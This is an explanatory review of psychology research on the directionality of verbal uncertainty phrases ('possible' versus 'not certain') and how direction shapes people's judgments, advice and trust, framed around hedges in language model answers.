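# Directional bias in the uncertainty phrases language models use with users

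## What the direction of an uncertainty phrase is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use uncertainty phrases, or hedges, in their answers. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "may", "probably" or "not certain". Most research on language models' hedges is about how much certainty they express. Psychologists who study ordinary speech have described another property of hedges, called directionality, or direction. Some hedges draw attention to an outcome happening, and others to it not happening. Two hedges can convey roughly the same probability but differ in direction. This raises the question of whether language models' hedges consistently lean in one direction, and whether that changes what users believe and do.

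Karl Halvor Teigen, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, set out the idea that uncertainty phrases have a direction in a 1987 conference talk. In his example, retold in Teigen (2025), *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, economic forecaster A says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and forecaster B says it is not quite certain that it will. Teigen asked one group of people which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, and two thirds picked B. They took "not quite certain" to mean below 100% but above 50%, perhaps 70%. He told a second group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two thirds picked A.

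These answers are inconsistent if the phrases only express probabilities. If the price reaches $20, the forecaster who had the higher probability in mind was closer to right, so B should win. A wins because "possible" pointed towards what happened, while "not quite certain" pointed away from it. Teigen meant this mainly as a demonstration, because he thought every speaker already knows about direction from everyday language. *Verbal probabilities*, a paper that compares probability words with numbers, cites other work with the same pattern, in which people judged "entirely possible" more correct and less surprising than "not quite certain" after the hoped-for outcome had occurred.

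The direction of an uncertainty phrase is whether it draws attention to the outcome happening or not happening, which is separate from the probability it conveys. Positive phrases ("possible", "likely", "some chance") suggest that something will happen or is true, while negative phrases ("uncertain", "unlikely", "doubtful", "not certain") suggest that it won't happen or is false. A speaker or model has a directional bias if it consistently leans towards one kind when either would fit the probability.

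### Probability, strength and desirability

People easily mistake a phrase's direction for the size of the probability, because the two go together in the most familiar phrases: "likely" is high and positive, "unlikely" is low and negative. In other phrases they can differ. In *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), participants in Britain and Ireland gave "a chance" an average probability of 41.7% and "not completely certain" 52.1%, so the positive phrase conveyed a lower probability than the negative one. Teigen's lecture gives a cruder example, a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single top prize of $1,000. Most students completed "it is possible to win ..." with $1,000, then completed "it is almost impossible to win ..." with the same amount.

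The probabilities people attach to such phrases vary widely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, cites studies in which people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools older studies of human readers and puts "possible" at about 46% and "uncertain" at about 36%. The order was reversed in *Decisions based on verbal probabilities* (Honda, Matsuka and Ueda, 2017), where 60 Japanese undergraduates rated which probabilities suited each phrase, and the best fit averaged 42% for "possible" and 47% for "uncertain". Nobody seems to disagree about the direction of either word. Experimenters who compare the two therefore have to check what probabilities their own participants attach to them, or they may mistake a difference in probability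 for an effect of direction.

Strength is a separate matter again. Studies of language models commonly sort wording into strengtheners, which express certainty ("definitely", "I'm sure"), weakeners, which express uncertainty ("might", "I'm not sure"), and plain statements with neither. Direction cuts across this. "Possibly" and "not certain" are both weakeners; "almost certain" and "almost impossible" both come close to certainty; and in each pair the two phrases point opposite ways. A count of weakeners therefore reveals nothing about direction unless the counter also lists the words. (The scale of strength has its own oddities. Teigen reports that people find a plain "Jack has two cars" more believable than the same claim with "it is certain that" in front, perhaps because the mention of certainty suggests that somebody had doubted it.)

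The direction of a phrase is separate from whether the outcome is welcome. As the medical examples in this table show, a positive phrase can convey bad news and a negative phrase can convey good news.

| | Desirable outcome | Undesirable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive phrase** | Recovery is possible | Side effects are possible |
| **Negative phrase** | Recovery is uncertain | Side effects are unlikely |

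A patient would find both "recovery is possible" and "side effects are unlikely" encouraging, although the phrases differ in direction. Some combinations of direction and desirability are more common than others in ordinary language. In a review of this research, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) points out that "it is quite doubtful that you will miss the train" sounds odd, as if the traveller were hoping to miss it. Some words also convey both direction and desirability. "Risk" and "hope" are both positive in direction, but "risk" implies a bad outcome and "hope" a good one.

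Gain-loss framing is closely related to the direction of an uncertainty phrase. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give on high-stakes decisions, contrasts "80% chance of success" with "20% chance of not succeeding". Both versions use the positive hedge "chance" but apply it to opposite outcomes, whereas a pure change of direction keeps the outcome fixed and changes the hedge.

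### The "because" test and the answering-word test

In 1995, Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun proposed what Teigen calls an "acid test" for direction. The experimenter puts the phrase into a sentence that ends in "because" and asks people to finish it. A coder then marks each reason as for or against the outcome. The phrase is positive if nearly all the reasons are for the outcome and negative if nearly all are against it.

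Natural endings for forecaster B's phrase, "It is not quite certain that the oil price will go up, because ...", include the opening of new oil fields or a growing supply. Those are reasons for the price to stay down, so "not quite certain" is negative, even though most people take it to mean a probability above one half. Natural endings for "It is possible that the oil price will go up, because ..." include greater demand, which is a reason for the price to rise, so "possible" is positive.

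In Teigen and Brun's other test, students judged how well "yes", "no", "yes, but" and "no, but" went with answers that contained a probability phrase. The answers with "but" are the useful ones, because what follows "but" should point the other way from the word before it. If someone asks whether the oil price will reach $20, "yes, but it is not quite certain" sounds natural and "no, but it is not quite certain" sounds strange, so "not quite certain" points towards "no". "No, but it is possible" sounds right, so "possible" points towards "yes". Juanchich and Villejoubert (2009), in *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, open with a similar exchange. A police officer says there is a chance that a suspect is guilty, and the defence lawyer, who may agree entirely on the probability of guilt, answers, "Yes, but it is not certain that he is."

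Free completions take time to code, so later researchers often supply the reasons themselves. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues did this in a 2025 set of experiments on climate forecasts, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They gave 301 UK residents a flood forecast containing one of four uncertainty phrases and asked them to choose between a reason for the flood (the area is close to the river) and a reason against it (the area is far from the river).

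| Phrase | Average probability people heard in it | Share choosing the reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18.7% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% |

The probabilities do not differ reliably from one another, but the reasons range from one side almost to the other. Two of the rows also show why directions are hard to count in a large body of text. "The likelihood is low" behaves much like "unlikely", but a search for negations would miss it because it contains no "not" or "un-". "A small probability" splits the participants almost evenly. Teigen's explanation in the review is that a small probability is still a probability, which suggests reasons for, while its smallness suggests reasons against.

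A rating task can reveal this kind of ambivalence, which a forced choice hides. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, showed people ready-made sentences that gave a reason either for or against an outcome. One sentence said a pupil called Anna was unlikely to pass a test because she had skipped her classes, and another said she was unlikely to pass because she had studied a lot. Participants rated how appropriate each sentence was from 1 to 5. A phrase's direction score is its rating with the reason for the outcome minus its rating with the reason against, so positive phrases score above zero and negative ones below. "Unlikely" scored well below zero. "A small chance", "a small likelihood" and "a small probability" were more positive than "unlikely" but still scored below zero. Whether "a small chance" is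 labelled positive or negative depends partly on which test the researcher picks.

Another way to measure direction is to ask people. In their study of combined forecasts, Teigen and colleagues asked participants whether a speaker who used a given phrase about rising stocks was trying to direct attention to the possibility that the stocks might go up, that they might not, or both. Participants mostly chose the first answer for "a chance" and the second for "not completely certain", although they chose "both" more often for these phrases than for "rather likely" or "rather unlikely". Adding "very" is another quick check, because it strengthens a phrase in its existing direction. "Very likely" means a higher probability than "likely", whereas "very unlikely" means a lower probability than "unlikely".

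The direction of percentages is harder to classify. According to Teigen's review, people usually complete "the team has an X% chance of success, because ..." with reasons for success, but far from always, and at 30% they do so only about half the time. In the stock experiment, even "30–40% likely" pointed more people up than down. A language model that switches from words to percentages therefore still conveys some direction, but more ambiguously.

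### Predicting direction from membership functions

All of these tests treat direction as something additional to the number. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, asked whether the number might be enough to predict direction. A membership function records how well a phrase fits each probability on the scale. Participants read a sentence containing a phrase such as "possible" and rate how well the phrase describes a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. A rating of zero means that the probability does not fit the phrase at all, and the top rating means that it is a perfect example. For most phrases, the plotted ratings rise to a single peak and then fall.

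Budescu and colleagues collected these curves, ran the sentence-completion test on the same phrases, and compared the two. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) summarises the resulting rule that positive phrases peak above 0.5 with a long tail towards low probabilities, and negative phrases peak below 0.5 with a long tail towards high ones. Juanchich and Villejoubert report that the rule works in 85% of cases. If the shape of the curve predicts a phrase's direction, "positive" may mostly mean "high", which is a serious challenge to the idea that direction is a separate property.

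The success of such a rule depends on which phrases are tested. Honda and colleagues list the average peaks of eight positive and eight negative phrases, chosen so that both kinds spread over much of the scale. The positive phrase "possible" peaks at 0.42 and the negative phrase "not certain" at 0.53, each on the wrong side of the middle. Across the whole list, the peak half of the rule sorts nine of the sixteen phrases correctly, barely better than chance. Skew might correct a few of the errors, and these are Japanese phrases in translation. The peak of a single word also varies. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite earlier work that places the peak of "possible" near 0.7. Among the students they tested in Leeds, it averaged 0.58 for neutral statements and 0.70 when the sentence was a criticism or an imposition, such as "you have made a big mistake".

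The rule probably works well on everyday vocabulary, in which most negative phrases mean low probabilities, but poorly on hedges near the middle of the scale, where a speaker has a real choice of direction and a directional bias would show. A test that asks a model to turn words into numbers therefore can't measure the model's direction. It can reveal a number shift, which is a difference between the probability a model attaches to a phrase and the one people attach to it. Negative phrases are poorly suited even to that purpose, because people translate them into numbers less precisely than positive ones, according to earlier research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

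### Hedges on events and hedges on answers

An uncertainty phrase can hedge an event, as in "It may rain", or the truth of the speaker's own answer, as in "I'm not sure, but it's Paris". The definition of direction extends to both. For an answer, a positive phrase such as "it's probably Paris" suggests that the answer is right, and a negative one such as "I'm not certain it's Paris" suggests that it is wrong. A sentence can contain both kinds of hedge, as in "I'm fairly sure that rain is unlikely", where the phrase about the answer is positive and the phrase about the rain is negative.

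The tests are harder to apply to first-person statements about facts, because most of them used impersonal phrases ("it is uncertain") about things that might happen. Teigen's review describes experiments in which people explained being "X% confident" by their knowledge, memories or skills, and explained an outcome's being "X% likely" more often by frequencies and other facts outside their control. Someone who completes "I'm not sure it's Paris, because ..." might well write "I never learned my capitals". That is a reason for doubt but not evidence against Paris, so a coder who must choose between "for" and "against" cannot classify it. Word order also matters. By the logic of the answering-word test, "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" turns back towards Paris after the "but", so the answer as a whole may point to truth although its only hedge is negative.

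Internal confidence is how sure a model is of its answer. Researchers estimate it from the model's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to the next word or piece of a word) or from how often its answers agree when they ask the same question many times. Verbalized confidence is the confidence expressed in the answer itself, in words or numbers. Calibration is agreement between verbalized confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that come with "80% sure" should be right. Faithfulness is agreement between verbalized and internal confidence. A model can be faithful but badly calibrated, for example if it gives the same wrong answer a hundred times and adds "certainly" each time.

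None of these measures captures direction. If a model's internal confidence that the answer is Paris is about 50%, "possibly Paris" and "I'm not certain it's Paris" could be equally faithful. A scoring system that converts both into similar numbers would treat them as the same answer, but a user might not. Users rely on a model's answer when they act on it instead of checking it, ignoring it or using their own. They may do so more readily when their attention is on the answer being right than when it is on the answer being wrong.

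Lists of probability phrases in psychology typically contain two to three times as many positive terms as negative ones, according to Teigen's review, and Juanchich and Villejoubert cite a study of television news in which 81% of the phrases were positive. A model that writes "likely" far more often than "unlikely" may therefore only be following ordinary English usage, so an even split between positive and negative phrases is not the obvious standard for it. Finding a directional bias of the model's own requires comparing its phrases with those people use to describe the same outcomes at the same probabilities.

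## Experiments on how direction changes people's judgments and choices

In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) tested whether changing only the direction of a phrase, with the outcome and its probability held fixed, changes what people advise. Participants read about a migraine patient called Marianne who was considering a new and controversial treatment. In the group told that the treatment had "some possibility" of helping her, nearly everyone would have advised her to try it. Only a third would have done so in the group told it was "quite uncertain" that the treatment would help, even though people judge the two phrases to mean about the same probability, around 30% to 35%.

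A third group read percentages instead of words, and 58% of them recommended the treatment. Compared with this baseline, people were more likely to recommend it after reading "some possibility" and less likely after reading "quite uncertain", so neither phrase was a neutral substitute for the number. The share recommending the treatment differed by around sixty percentage points between the two phrases.

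People also use direction to guess what a speaker will do. In two further experiments by Teigen and Brun, participants expected people who described their own chances of success in positive terms to make different decisions from people who described the same chances in negative terms.

Teigen and Brun continued this work in *Verbal probabilities* (2003). Participants rated positive phrases as more optimistic than negative ones when the outcome was good, and as more correct when the outcome then occurred. Both results held when people gave the positive and negative phrases the same probability. So the advantage of a phrase whose direction matches the outcome, as in the oil-price example, doesn't depend on a difference in probability.

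Direction also affects how people reason about combinations of events. Suppose two independent events each have a 40% chance of happening. The chance that both happen is 16%, and the chance that at least one happens is 64%. A well-known error is to judge "both" as more probable than one event alone. In the last of the 1999 experiments, people made this error less often with negative phrases, because they see that two "uncertain" outcomes together are "very uncertain". Two "likely" events, by contrast, can seem likelier together than either does alone. For "at least one", positive phrases led to fewer errors. People may make their judgment more extreme in the direction of the phrase, which is correct for "both" if the phrases are negative and for "at least one" if they are positive.

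### Words compared with percentages

People mostly read percentages as positive, even fairly low ones. A forecaster who replaces "a 20% chance" with "unlikely" therefore changes the direction as well as the format. Replacing "a 70% chance" with "likely" changes only the format, because both are positive. If people respond to direction rather than format, they should react differently to words and percentages when the probability is low, and similarly when it is high.

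Four experiments on a hypothetical financial expert's forecast, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, found this difference. Participants took low-probability forecasts more pessimistically in words than in the equivalent percentages. They also inferred that the expert was recommending whatever fitted the direction of the phrase, and these inferences statistically explained the effect of the format on their decisions. (Such an analysis can't prove the order of events. Someone might decide first and then attribute the decision to the expert.)

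Another pair of experiments looked at forecasters' credibility after the outcome is known. Earlier research had found that when an event happened, forecasters who had called it "unlikely" lost more credibility than those who had given it a 20% chance. A range of 10% to 30% protected forecasters just as a single figure did, so exactness wasn't the reason. People might prefer numbers, or they might blame the forecaster who said "unlikely" for pointing toward the wrong outcome. When the forecast turns out to be right, the percentage should still do better if people prefer numbers, but "unlikely" should do better if direction matters.

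The researchers asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine an adviser's forecast about whether a share would rise substantially over the next year. The adviser said a rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants then imagined that they had followed the forecast, learned what the share had done, and rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment with 601 people repeated this using 25% and 75%. The effect sizes in the table are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

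| Forecast and result | Which adviser seemed more credible | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability, share rose | The one who gave a percentage | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low probability, share fell | The one who said "unlikely" | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High probability, either result | No reliable difference | – | – |

The reversal in the second row is strong evidence against a general preference for numbers. The second experiment also tested whether people took "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than "a 25% chance", which would have made the adviser more wrong when the share rose. On average, they translated "unlikely" as 48%. That is about double what most studies find, so some participants may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, but the error is in the wrong direction to explain the result.

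Before learning the outcome, participants had also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. For low probabilities, they rated words as conveying a recommendation more clearly than percentages did, but a probability less clearly. An adviser's credibility depended strongly on whether a clear recommendation had proved right or wrong. After accounting for this, the researchers found almost no remaining relation between credibility and the forecast's numerical error. Similarly, in separate experiments on flood forecasts, direction was a better predictor than probability of how correct and how surprising people found a forecast.

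Teigen concludes that words are in a way more informative than numbers for decision-makers. This is an advantage only if the speaker meant to recommend something, because a forecaster who says "unlikely" out of habit appears to give the same advice as one who wants to discourage an investment.

### A lottery experiment with the opposite pattern

One weakness of comparing words with percentages is that words are also vaguer. People generally dislike betting on unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, and "likely" leaves the odds less clear than "75%". In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether this vagueness affects how much people will pay for a gamble.

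The researchers recruited 200 people in Britain and had each draw a ticket from each of five virtual urns. A winning ticket was worth 200 pence and a losing one nothing. Fifty-one participants were told the chance of winning as a percentage, and the other 149 were told it in words that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its reports. Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. If a random offer between 0 and 200 pence exceeded their price, they sold the ticket. Otherwise, they kept it and took the result. One of the five rounds counted for real money. Under these rules, participants did best by naming the price at which they were indifferent between selling the ticket and keeping it.

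The last column of the table compares the two groups after the researchers matched them on age and sex and included only people who translated the phrase roughly as intended. This largely removes the number shift.

| Chance of winning | Expected value of ticket (pence) | Average price with percentages | Average price with words | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / "exceptionally unlikely" | 2 | 74.8 | 75.8 | −3.4 |
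| 25% / "unlikely" | 50 | 97.8 | 89.3 | −10.4 |
| 50% / "about as likely as not" | 100 | 120.5 | 109.0 | −13.9 |
| 75% / "likely" | 150 | 153.8 | 140.3 | −23.5 |
| 99% / "virtually certain" | 198 | 173.4 | 163.2 | −6.4 |

If direction affects people's choices, the first two rows should show a gap between words and percentages, because the words there are negative. The last two should show no gap, because the words and percentages are both positive. The results were nearly the opposite, with statistically reliable differences only at 50% and 75%. People paid less for a "likely" win than for a 75% one, although both phrases point to winning.

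Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion. Other research suggests that people avoid ambiguity mainly when the chance of a gain is moderate or high, and may even seek it when the chance is low. At low probabilities, a liking for ambiguity could then raise the price of an "unlikely" win while the negative direction lowered it, and these could cancel out. The researchers say their experiment can't separate the two effects.

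The lottery is also a weak test of low probabilities. The standard error of the matched difference for "unlikely" was about 11 pence, so the data are compatible with a fall of about 30 pence or a rise of about 10. Participants also asked about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average. The urn on the screen held only ten tickets, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% chance, and perhaps many people did not base their price on the stated odds. The experiment still shows convincingly that switching from numbers to words can change choices for reasons unrelated to direction. That makes the other comparisons of words with percentages less conclusive too, although vagueness alone can't easily explain why "unlikely" helped an adviser who turned out to be right.

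### Positive and negative phrases for the same small risk

Comparing two verbal phrases largely avoids this problem. Juanchich and colleagues ran eight preregistered climate experiments with a total of 4,150 participants. Most comparisons were between "unlikely" and a positive phrase such as "a small possibility" or "a small probability".

One experiment gave 481 people in Britain a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise. Participants then filled in an amount that was "unlikely" or had "a small possibility" of occurring. For "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". The 86% of participants who answered every comprehension question correctly chose extreme values just as often as the rest, so misreading the graph wasn't the cause. When the researchers asked for percentages, the same participants gave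 "unlikely" a slightly higher probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%). People can therefore say that "unlikely" means about a one-in-four chance and still use it for things they don't expect to happen at all.

In another of the studies, 414 people read newspaper headlines that attributed a forecast to a climate scientist. They estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree and how solid the evidence was. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, both ratings were clearly higher with "a small possibility" than with "unlikely" (d = 1.17 for agreement and 0.77 for evidence). For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the effect on agreement was small (d = 0.21) and the effect on evidence was not reliable.

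In 2020, Juanchich and colleagues studied repeated decisions with a game in which 55 students played a landslide expert. In each round, the student read a forecast, decided whether to evacuate an area, and then learned whether a landslide had occurred. Students gained 20 points for a justified evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. If they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points if a landslide occurred and none otherwise. Each student made 48 decisions, half with the IPCC's terms ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and so on) and half with positive alternatives. Before the game, the students had interpreted the two sets of phrases as conveying similar probabilities.

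The students evacuated more often with the positive phrases at every level of probability. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% for the negative phrases, but ordered more needless evacuations, 31% against 17%. They therefore made more wrong decisions with the positive phrases, but still earned more points, because a missed landslide lost far more points than a needless evacuation. With a landslide risk of 33%, for example, evacuating earns 0.33 × 20 − 0.67 × 5, or about 3 points on average, while staying loses 0.33 × 50, or about 16. If needless evacuations had lost more points than missed landslides, the students could have scored higher with the negative phrases.

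The effect on evacuations was clear and persisted through many rounds of feedback, although it was smaller in the middle of the game than at the beginning and end. A test found no overall difference between the two vocabularies in the mix of correct and incorrect outcomes, only differences that varied with the round and the probability. The students found the negative phrases more useful for making a decision, but they had more trust in a forecaster who used positive ones and blamed that forecaster less for a decision that went wrong. These results fit the financial experiments, in which a negative forecast gave clear guidance but reflected worse on the adviser when the event happened.

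### Combining two forecasts

People who consult more than one source have to combine their phrases. Earlier research found that when two advisers both call a rise in a share price "rather likely", many listeners conclude that it is "quite likely" or even "very likely". When both advisers say "rather unlikely", listeners think a rise is less likely still. When both gave the same percentage, most people kept that figure. The researchers thought that high probabilities reinforce each other upwards and low ones downwards. But "rather likely" and "rather unlikely" also differ in direction, and that difference might equally be the cause.

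Teigen and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding "a chance", a positive phrase that conveys a probability below 50%, and "not completely certain", a negative phrase that conveys one slightly above 50%. In their first study, 597 people rated from 1 to 10 how likely a share was to rise, first after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst repeated it word for word.

| Forecast from both analysts | Rating after one | Rating after two | Change |
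|---|---|---|---|
| Rather likely | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| A chance | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| Not completely certain | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| Rather unlikely | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |

The ratings moved with the direction of the phrase. Even participants who at first put "a chance" in the lower half of the scale either raised their ratings or left them unchanged. If probability explained the ratings, these participants would have lowered them. Percentages, even the low range of 30% to 40%, also raised ratings, which is further evidence that people read them as mildly positive.

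The third study shows how this works with two different forecasts. Suppose Paula says there is "a chance" that a company's shares will be profitable, and Tracey says it is "rather likely". People who judged such forecasts separately put them at 41.1% and 59.9%, an average of about 50%. A different group, who heard both forecasts about the same company, estimated 54.3%. Now suppose Paula says "rather unlikely" and Tracey says "not completely certain". People who judged these separately put them at 29.8% and 50.0%, an average of about 40%, but those who heard both estimated 33.2%. The combined estimate was therefore about 4 points above the average for the positive pair and more than 6 points below it for the negative pair. For a pair of numerical ranges, 30–40% and 60–70%, it was only 2 points above.

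This study had 920 participants, but it separates direction from probability less cleanly than the first one because the negative pair started 10 points lower. The 4- and 6-point shifts are also modest. Participants thought that two analysts broadly agreed when they used phrases with the same direction, but disagreed when they gave the two numerical ranges. This may partly explain why the phrases reinforce each other.

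The effect was barely visible in other designs. In the second study, 477 people heard two different forecasts one after the other. The order affected their final ratings far more than the direction did, and the ratings moved strongly towards the second analyst's forecast. In the fourth study, 200 people chose a phrase instead of a number. After two forecasts of "a chance", 64% repeated "a chance", 28% moved up to "a fair chance" and 8% moved down to "a small chance". After two forecasts of "not certain", 88% repeated it, 9% moved down and 3% moved up. Most people didn't shift, but those who did tended to go the expected way, even among people who thought that both phrases meant about 50%.

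Teigen and colleagues didn't test pairs of phrases that point in opposite directions, such as "possible" from one adviser and "not certain" from another. They suspect listeners would hear a disagreement and that the phrases would reinforce each other less.

### Where the effect is weak

An Oslo study tested whether people mainly read uncertainty phrases as probabilities or follow their direction. Participants mostly treated the phrases as information about probability and seemed less influenced by direction, though they didn't ignore it.

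This result is easier to reconcile with the others if the effect of direction depends on the type of question. Direction has its largest effects on questions with two opposite answers, such as whether to recommend a treatment, which reason fits or which forecaster was right. Its effects are much smaller when people state a probability, as the shifts of 4 to 6 points in combined forecasts show. People stating a probability can repeat the middling one they heard, but when they have to choose between yes and no, the direction of the phrase may be their only basis for choosing. No single experiment has compared these types of question systematically, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

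Direction has inconsistent effects on people's feelings. In the fifth climate study by Juanchich and colleagues, 802 people read one version of an IPCC forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C. Those who read that this was "unlikely" estimated on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Yet all the groups were about equally concerned. One participant remarked that the negative wording could itself be alarming because it sounded like a denial of how serious things were. In the sixth study, with 873 people, the positive phrase produced more concern about both temperature and winter rainfall.

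The sixth study also showed that readers' expectations matter. For a temperature forecast that assumed low greenhouse gas emissions, people again saw more scientific agreement behind "a small probability" than behind "unlikely". The difference wasn't reliable for a forecast that assumed high emissions, and for rainfall, wording had no overall effect on perceived agreement. The researchers suggest that wording made little difference when the forecast exceeded what participants already expected. A positive phrase may therefore not persuade someone who finds a claim hard to believe.

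The effect also fades towards the ends of the probability scale. Juanchich and colleagues asked people which reasons suited a forecast about a school test. The answers differed between positive and negative phrases for very low, low and medium probabilities, but not reliably for extremely low ones. "An exceptionally small chance" of passing and "exceptionally unlikely" to pass both suggest reasons for failure. Near the top of the scale, nearly all ordinary phrases are positive, and direction can make little difference between "likely" and "70%". The clearest results are for probabilities of roughly 10% to 60%.

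Direction had a stronger effect on bilingual speakers of Chinese and English in their native language than in their second, so results from native speakers may overstate the effect on people who read advice in a foreign language.

Almost all of these experiments used a single forecast of a future event from a human expert, and Teigen, Juanchich and a small group of collaborators ran many of them. The financial experiments are a useful check because researchers outside that group ran them. None of the studies tested a hedge on a factual answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it's Paris". Someone who asks a factual question may already have an answer in mind or be able to look it up, whereas Marianne's advisers had little to go on except the phrase.

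## Why speakers choose one direction, and what listeners infer from it

In one study that Teigen reviews, people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%. Yet when people explain why an outcome is uncertain, nearly all give reasons against it. Psychologists who study pragmatics, or what speakers do with words in conversation, see this as a clue that people use probability phrases to show which conclusion they support. On their account, the phrases make this clear even when the probability is vague.

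Speakers can often describe the same chance with a phrase that points toward an event happening or one that points toward it not happening. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), Norwegian students gave "possible" an average probability of 52.6% and "not certain" 48.1%, so speakers must choose between the two for some reason other than probability.

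### Reasons for choosing a direction

One reason speakers choose a direction is to correct an expectation. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010), in *Is guilt 'likely' or 'not certain'?*, described a profiler who tells the police how likely a suspect is to be guilty. If the profiler's estimate had risen from, say, 30% to 60%, participants expected a positive phrase such as "probable". If it had fallen from, say, 90% to 60%, they expected a negative one such as "not certain". They also expected a positive phrase when the profiler's estimate was higher than another speaker's, and a negative one when it was lower.

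In a third experiment, participants chose phrases for two different suspects, and the contrast between the suspects had no effect on their choices. That makes sense if speakers use direction to correct a mistaken view, because a low probability for one suspect isn't a mistaken view of the other.

Speakers also choose a direction to recommend or warn. Someone who says it is "possible" that a horse will win seems to encourage a bet, and someone who says it is "not certain" seems to discourage one. Investors apparently read an adviser's "unlikely" this way in the experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019).

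Politeness is another motive. Bonnefon and Villejoubert imagine a woman who complains to a close friend that men pay her little attention. The friend replies that it is "probable" that her bad breath makes men uncomfortable. The friend may have no doubt about this and say "probable" only to soften the criticism. Saying "unlikely" would withdraw it, so the friend needs a positive phrase. A negative phrase can be equally tactful if the speaker applies it to the opposite claim, as in saying "I'm not certain you're right" to mean "you're wrong".

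Finally, a speaker may want to limit blame. A doctor who calls an infection "possible" is partly protected from blame whether or not the patient turns out to have it. The safer direction depends on which mistake the speaker fears. "Possible" is safer for someone worried about missing a danger, and "not certain" is safer for someone worried about raising a false alarm.

English speakers seem to use positive phrases by default. Positive phrases outnumber negative ones in researchers' lists and in television news, and Teigen reports an even larger majority when people describe chance events spontaneously. People also use positive words to name the whole scale. "How likely is it?" is a neutral question, but someone who asks "How unlikely is it?" assumes that the probability is low. Linguists call the neutral word in such a pair unmarked and the other one marked.

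A negation usually implies that somebody has suggested what it denies. "It's not certain that the shop is open" sounds like a reply to someone who thought it was. A listener can therefore infer more from a negative phrase than from a positive one, which the speaker may have used out of habit.

This default can disappear when speakers start from a number. Juanchich and Villejoubert had French students play a profiler and put a computer's estimate of a suspect's guilt into their own words. Everyone given an estimate of 20% chose a negative phrase, although a positive one such as "a small chance" would also have fitted, and everyone given 80% chose a positive phrase. Information about the suspect's past changed how strongly the phrases pointed in a direction, but not which direction they pointed. The researchers suggest that the numbers may have encouraged analytical thinking, or that students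 didn't want to risk accusing an innocent man. The experiment didn't include probabilities near the middle of the scale, where speakers have the most freedom to choose a direction.

### Why following direction may be sensible

In the migraine experiment, people gave very different advice on the same facts depending on whether the phrase was "some possibility" or "quite uncertain." Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that such a difference is a framing error only if the two descriptions are "information equivalent," meaning that the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. If the listener can learn something from that choice, reacting differently needn't be a mistake, even if the descriptions are logically equivalent.

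Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef. Calling it "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean, and calling it "25% fat" implies that beef is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the first description may be responding to what it implies about other beef.

The same reasoning applies to probability phrases if speakers choose them consistently. Honda and colleagues describe experiments in which speakers had to convey a 50% chance in words. Speakers who had expected a lower chance tended to prefer positive phrases, and those who had expected a higher one tended to prefer negative phrases. Listeners could infer the speaker's earlier expectation from the phrase. Someone who hears that a treatment has "some possibility" of helping can infer that its chances are better than the speaker had expected, while "quite uncertain" suggests that they are worse.

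Honda and colleagues model this as a comparison with remembered probabilities. The listener's subjective value for a probability is

r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of probabilities in the comparison, including the one the listener is judging, and R is its rank counted from the lowest. Compared with 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 50%, a 40% chance ranks fifth of six, so its value is 4/5, or 0.8. Compared with 20%, 30%, 70%, 80% and 90%, it ranks third, and its value is only 0.4. The researchers' hypothesis is that a positive phrase brings low probabilities to mind for comparison, and a negative phrase high ones.

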